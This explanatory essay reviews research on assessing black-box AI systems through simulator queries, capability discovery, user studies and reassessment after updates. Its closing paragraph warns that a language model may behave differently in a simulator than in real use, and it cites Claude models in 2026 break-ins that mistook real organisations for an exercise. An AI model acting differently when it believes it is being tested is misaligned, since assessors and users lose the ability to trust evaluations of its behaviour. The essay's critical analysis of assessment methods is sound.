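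The definition also has a familiar weakness. If the designers assume a trained user but the actual user is untrained, the guarantee no longer applies, and the maker can once again blame the operator. Bajcsy and Fisac want systems to stay safe for any conceivable human behaviour, but they let designers exclude some of it, such as knowingly harmful actions, and that exclusion would leave out the fraudster.

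Their model also lets the person's beliefs and intentions change during the interaction. For example, someone might check every booking that an agent makes in the first week and, after 50 correct ones, stop checking. A single test of learnability, such as the hours to proficiency, would miss this change because it would have ended before the person stopped checking.

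## How can a non-expert find out what an AI system can do?

At the end of the 2021 paper, Srivastava argues that outsiders should be able to assess any AI system, however its makers built it. Srivastava asks what minimal interface a system would need for this, and how assessors could keep their assessments current when the system learns or is updated.

Srivastava favours a *query-response interface*, in which an assessment program connects the AI system to a simulator, gives the system instructions and observes what happens. He considers it natural to require this interface, because developers already test AI systems in simulators and every taskable system has to accept instructions. More transparent systems could also answer broader questions. An assessor might ask a factory robot in which situations it could build a given product, instead of testing it in every situation. Srivastava expects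 the public to prefer products that are easier to assess. Buyers would need to see the assessments for this to happen, and the paper does not discuss who would publish them.

Srivastava's lab had already built such an assessor. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava 2019; published by AAAI in 2021) describes a customer who wants a robot to deliver groceries but doubts that it can do the job. The customer could ask a human courier "Would you collect orders for several people?" and "Would you carry refrigerated food in an ordinary bag?" In summer, two yeses would be worrying. But people who are new to a machine often don't know what to ask, so the assessment program chooses the questions for them.

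The assessor needs a simulator in which the system can carry out instructions, the system's instruction set, and a user vocabulary. The instruction set is just a list of names, such as "load truck", with no explanation of what they do. The user vocabulary is the set of concepts that the user already understands, each with a test that a computer can run on the simulator. For example, "the package is at the depot" might be true whenever the package's coordinates fall inside the depot. The system does not have to know this vocabulary, and the assessor treats the system as a *black box*, without looking at its internal workings.

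### Why guessing fails

The assessor describes each action by its preconditions and effects. Preconditions are the facts that must hold before the system can perform the action, and effects are the facts that the action makes true or false. For instance, the system can load a package into a truck only if both are in the same place. Afterwards, the package is in the truck and no longer in that place.

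Even a very simple system has a huge number of possible descriptions. Suppose it has two actions and the user's vocabulary contains five facts. An action may require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The action may then make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, because making a fact true when it already had to be true is the same as leaving it unchanged, and likewise for false. Seven combinations for each of the ten action-fact pairs give 7¹⁰, or 282,475,249, possible descriptions, which would take about nine years to check at one per second.

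### How the interrogation works

The *agent interrogation algorithm* starts with an empty description and fills one gap at a time. A gap is the role of a single fact in either the preconditions or the effects of a single action. For example, there are three hypotheses about how loading affects the package's location: loading removes the package from its location, leaves it there, or puts it there.

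The algorithm picks two of these hypotheses and looks for a starting situation and a sequence of instructions for which they predict different results. Ordinary planning software can do this search, because it amounts to planning how to reach a point where the predictions differ. The algorithm then has the real system carry out the instructions in the simulator. It records how many steps the system completed and the final situation, and discards any hypothesis that conflicts with the result.

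One simulated loading is enough here. The package starts at the depot and ends up in the truck, no longer at the depot. Only the first hypothesis predicts this, so the algorithm can drop the other two and every complete description that contains either. In the example with two actions and five facts, settling one effect like this would reduce the 282 million possible descriptions to about 81 million. If the package had stayed at the depot, the test could not have distinguished "leaves it there" from "puts it there", but the two would be equivalent because a package has to be at the depot before the truck can load it there.

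Longer sequences of instructions can reveal more. If the assessor tells the system to load the same package twice, the first attempt works and the second fails, because the package is no longer at the depot. A description that didn't mention that loading removes the package from the depot would wrongly predict that both attempts would work.

Some queries fail without ruling out either hypothesis. For example, early on the algorithm may not have learned that a package must be present to be loaded, so it tells the truck to load one that isn't there. The algorithm then finds a similar situation in which loading works, and tests the facts that differ between the two situations to see which ones matter.

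Verma and colleagues proved that this process always ends, and that every description it returns predicts the same behaviour as the system's true one. They tested it on ten benchmark problems from a planning competition, with the rules hidden from the algorithm. Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, has 30 gaps by their count, and the algorithm needed 17 queries to fill them. It needed 68 queries for the 216 gaps in the delivery problem Logistics, and 535 for the 2,000 gaps in the card game Freecell. The average time per query was 18 milliseconds for Gripper and just over 2 seconds for Freecell.

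They also compared it with FAMA, a program that learns from recordings of a system's behaviour. FAMA sometimes got close to the right description sooner, but its accuracy kept rising and falling, so it was hard to know when to stop. Recordings can easily mislead a learner. If a truck has only loaded packages in daylight, the recordings can't show whether it needs daylight, but an assessor with a simulator can test the truck at night.

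These results rest on two strong assumptions. The system must be deterministic, so the same instruction in the same situation always has the same result. The situation must be fully observable, so no relevant fact is hidden from the assessor. The rules of the benchmark problems were also already written as preconditions and effects. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can recover such a description when one exists, but they provide much less evidence about systems without one.

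Verma and colleagues suggest that their assessor would help systems reach Level II, where operators can easily learn to use them safely. The experiments don't test this, because they measured the accuracy of the descriptions and the number of queries, and nobody had to learn to use a system.

### From keystrokes to capabilities

A correct description of every action can still be nearly useless to a beginner. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) illustrates this with a game like *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat the monster Ganon, get a key and leave through a door. The actions are keystrokes. For example, pressing W moves Link up one cell if he is facing up and nothing is in the way.

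A novice and an expert playing a video game have the same keys, so a list of the available keystrokes doesn't show whether a particular player can defeat the villain Ganon. Defeating Ganon is a *capability*, a high-level result that a system can bring about by its own planning. A software update can add or remove capabilities even if every key still does the same thing.

To find capabilities, the algorithm gives the system random tasks and records what the system does. It translates the recordings into the user's vocabulary, which leaves out most of the detail on the screen. Dozens of slightly different images may translate to "Link is next to Ganon, and Ganon is alive". The algorithm treats each change in the translated situation as a possible capability. It then merges similar cases, so that defeating Ganon in different cells counts as a single capability.

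These first descriptions are incomplete, so the algorithm then queries the system, as before. Each query gives the system a starting situation and a target situation, and checks whether it can get from one to the other by any means. The algorithm doesn't use commands such as "defeat Ganon" because the system may not be able to interpret the user's terms. In the finished description, defeating Ganon requires him to be undefeated and in a cell next to Link's. Afterwards, Ganon is defeated and that cell is empty.

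The algorithm can describe only capabilities that appear in the recordings. Verma and colleagues proved that it would eventually find every capability the vocabulary can express, but their proof assumes an unlimited supply of recordings in which each capability has some chance of appearing. With a limited supply, the algorithm could easily miss a dangerous capability that the system rarely uses.

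### Did the descriptions help people?

The same paper reports a user study with 108 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers explained the game's rules to all participants, then gave half of them descriptions of the keystrokes and the other half descriptions of six capabilities. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions. Each question showed two pictures of the game and asked which sequence of keystrokes or capabilities would lead from the first to the second.

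The researchers discarded 23 responses and reported results for 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group, which leaves one person unaccounted for. The capability group answered all five questions faster, and each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). It also gave more correct answers, but the paper reports no significance test for accuracy.

People mostly understood the capability descriptions. When asked to choose a short label for each, all 43 participants got four of the six right. But 16% took the description of picking up the key to mean breaking it, and 9% confused going to the door with going to a wall. Confusing "pick up" with "break" is harmless in a game but would be more worrying with a household robot.

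Keystrokes are a weak comparison for the algorithm's descriptions. Some answers in the keystroke group listed more than ten key presses, which anyone would find slow to follow, so the study partly confirms that short plans are easier to read than long ones. Comparing the descriptions with a page of instructions written by a person, or with ten minutes of watching the system play, would have been a harder test.

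The study measured whether people could predict the game, but nobody had to operate the system or avoid causing harm with it. To assess E5, the ease-of-learning dimension, the researchers would have had to measure how much training people needed to use a system safely.

The lab has a separate interface, JEDAI, that helps beginners learn to instruct robots. The lab's researchers have suggested that JEDAI and the assessor together could bring systems to Level II. The assessor would find out what a robot can do, and JEDAI would help people learn to use it.

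### Systems that change or behave unpredictably

A description of an AI system can go out of date when the system is updated. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) gives the example of a rover that could collect rock samples with its battery half full, but needs a full battery after an update. Mission planners who don't know this will struggle to collect enough samples. Watching the rover may not reveal the problem, because it might never try to collect a rock on half a battery. The paper's program, DAAISy, therefore starts from the old description and some recent observations, and queries the rover about whatever may have changed. The main result is that the work needed for reassessment is proportional to how much the system has changed.

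Many systems also produce different results from the same instruction. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, describe a café robot that picks up an item 70% of the time, loses its charge 20% of the time and does nothing 10% of the time. Their program, QACE, works out which outcomes are possible, then estimates their probabilities by counting how often each occurs. They tested it on five simulated systems, four of which allowed a comparison with an earlier method, GLIB. QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as one version of GLIB to reach the accuracy at which that version levelled off.

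In *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025) extended this work to systems built on language models. In one, GPT-4.1-mini had to navigate a small grid with lava, locked doors and a key. In another, Llama-3.1-8B chose the actions of a simulated robot that moved blocks on a table. The researchers also tested an agent trained to play the cooking game *Overcooked*, a conventional planning program, and a model that worked from pictures of blocks.

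The method keeps two descriptions of the system, both consistent with everything observed so far. The pessimistic description covers only situations the assessor has already seen. The optimistic one extends each observed pattern to every situation the evidence does not rule out. The assessor looks for instructions on which the two differ, gives them to the system, and uses the results to bring the descriptions closer together. When time runs out, the assessor returns the pessimistic description because it is safer to rely on in unfamiliar situations.

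Bramblett and colleagues measured error as the gap between the predicted and observed probabilities of each outcome. Compared with an assessor that explored at random, the better version of their method had about 60% less error on the grid and 20% less on the block-moving robot. Well-chosen questions helped less with the robot because its behaviour was so erratic.

The descriptions showed some odd weaknesses. The grid agent fetched the blue key 80% of the time when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started near the key. The robot put the green block on the yellow one only about 6% of the time, and 40% of the time it picked up the whole tower instead. When the two blocks were close together, it often mistook the yellow one for the green one.

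Both language models are small and well behind the best models of late 2026, so these failures are weak evidence about current agents. The form of the descriptions may be a more lasting problem. Bramblett and colleagues tried to turn the descriptions into general rules, but the rules predicted poorly. For instance, the grid agent could fetch the key from some parts of the grid but not from others with the same connections. An accurate description of such a system has to list many special cases, and a beginner would have to learn them. The paper does not include a user study to test whether people could use such a list.

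### Where an assessment can mislead

All these methods depend on an accurate simulator. If the simulated floor is always dry, the assessor will never discover that a robot slips on a wet one. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the simulator carry over into the description, and suggest that other researchers could develop ways to verify simulators. Verma, Karia and Srivastava also point out that users may not have a simulator. If the system's maker supplies one, the assessment is only partly independent.

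Srivastava's view that simulators are a natural requirement is fairly convincing for factory robots, but less so for a consumer agent such as OpenAI's Dots. A simulator for a dot would need realistic websites, thousands of apps and people who reply to its emails. The 2025 method also needs to return the simulator to any earlier state, so it would not work on real accounts, where a sent email can't be taken back.

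The user vocabulary is another source of error. In one example from the capability paper, a block counts as "on" another if it is directly above it, so a block hanging from a crane over another would count as "on" it. Missing words may do more harm than imprecise ones. Verma and colleagues proved that QACE's description predicts no impossible outcomes even when the vocabulary lacks some relevant concepts, but the description may be incomplete. If the vocabulary has no word for a scratched floor, the description of a robot moving a table will never mention scratches. A beginner is unlikely to notice the omission, because the concept was missing from the beginner's own vocabulary.

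Finally, the method assumes that the system behaves in the simulator as it would in ordinary use. That is reasonable for a planning program that follows fixed rules, but much less safe for a language model that can judge whether its surroundings are real. The Claude models in the 2026 break-ins, for example, mistook real organisations for part of an exercise. An assessor that tests such a model only in a simulator may learn only how it behaves in simulators. More queries will not correct this if the model's behaviour depends on a clue that the simulator never provides.
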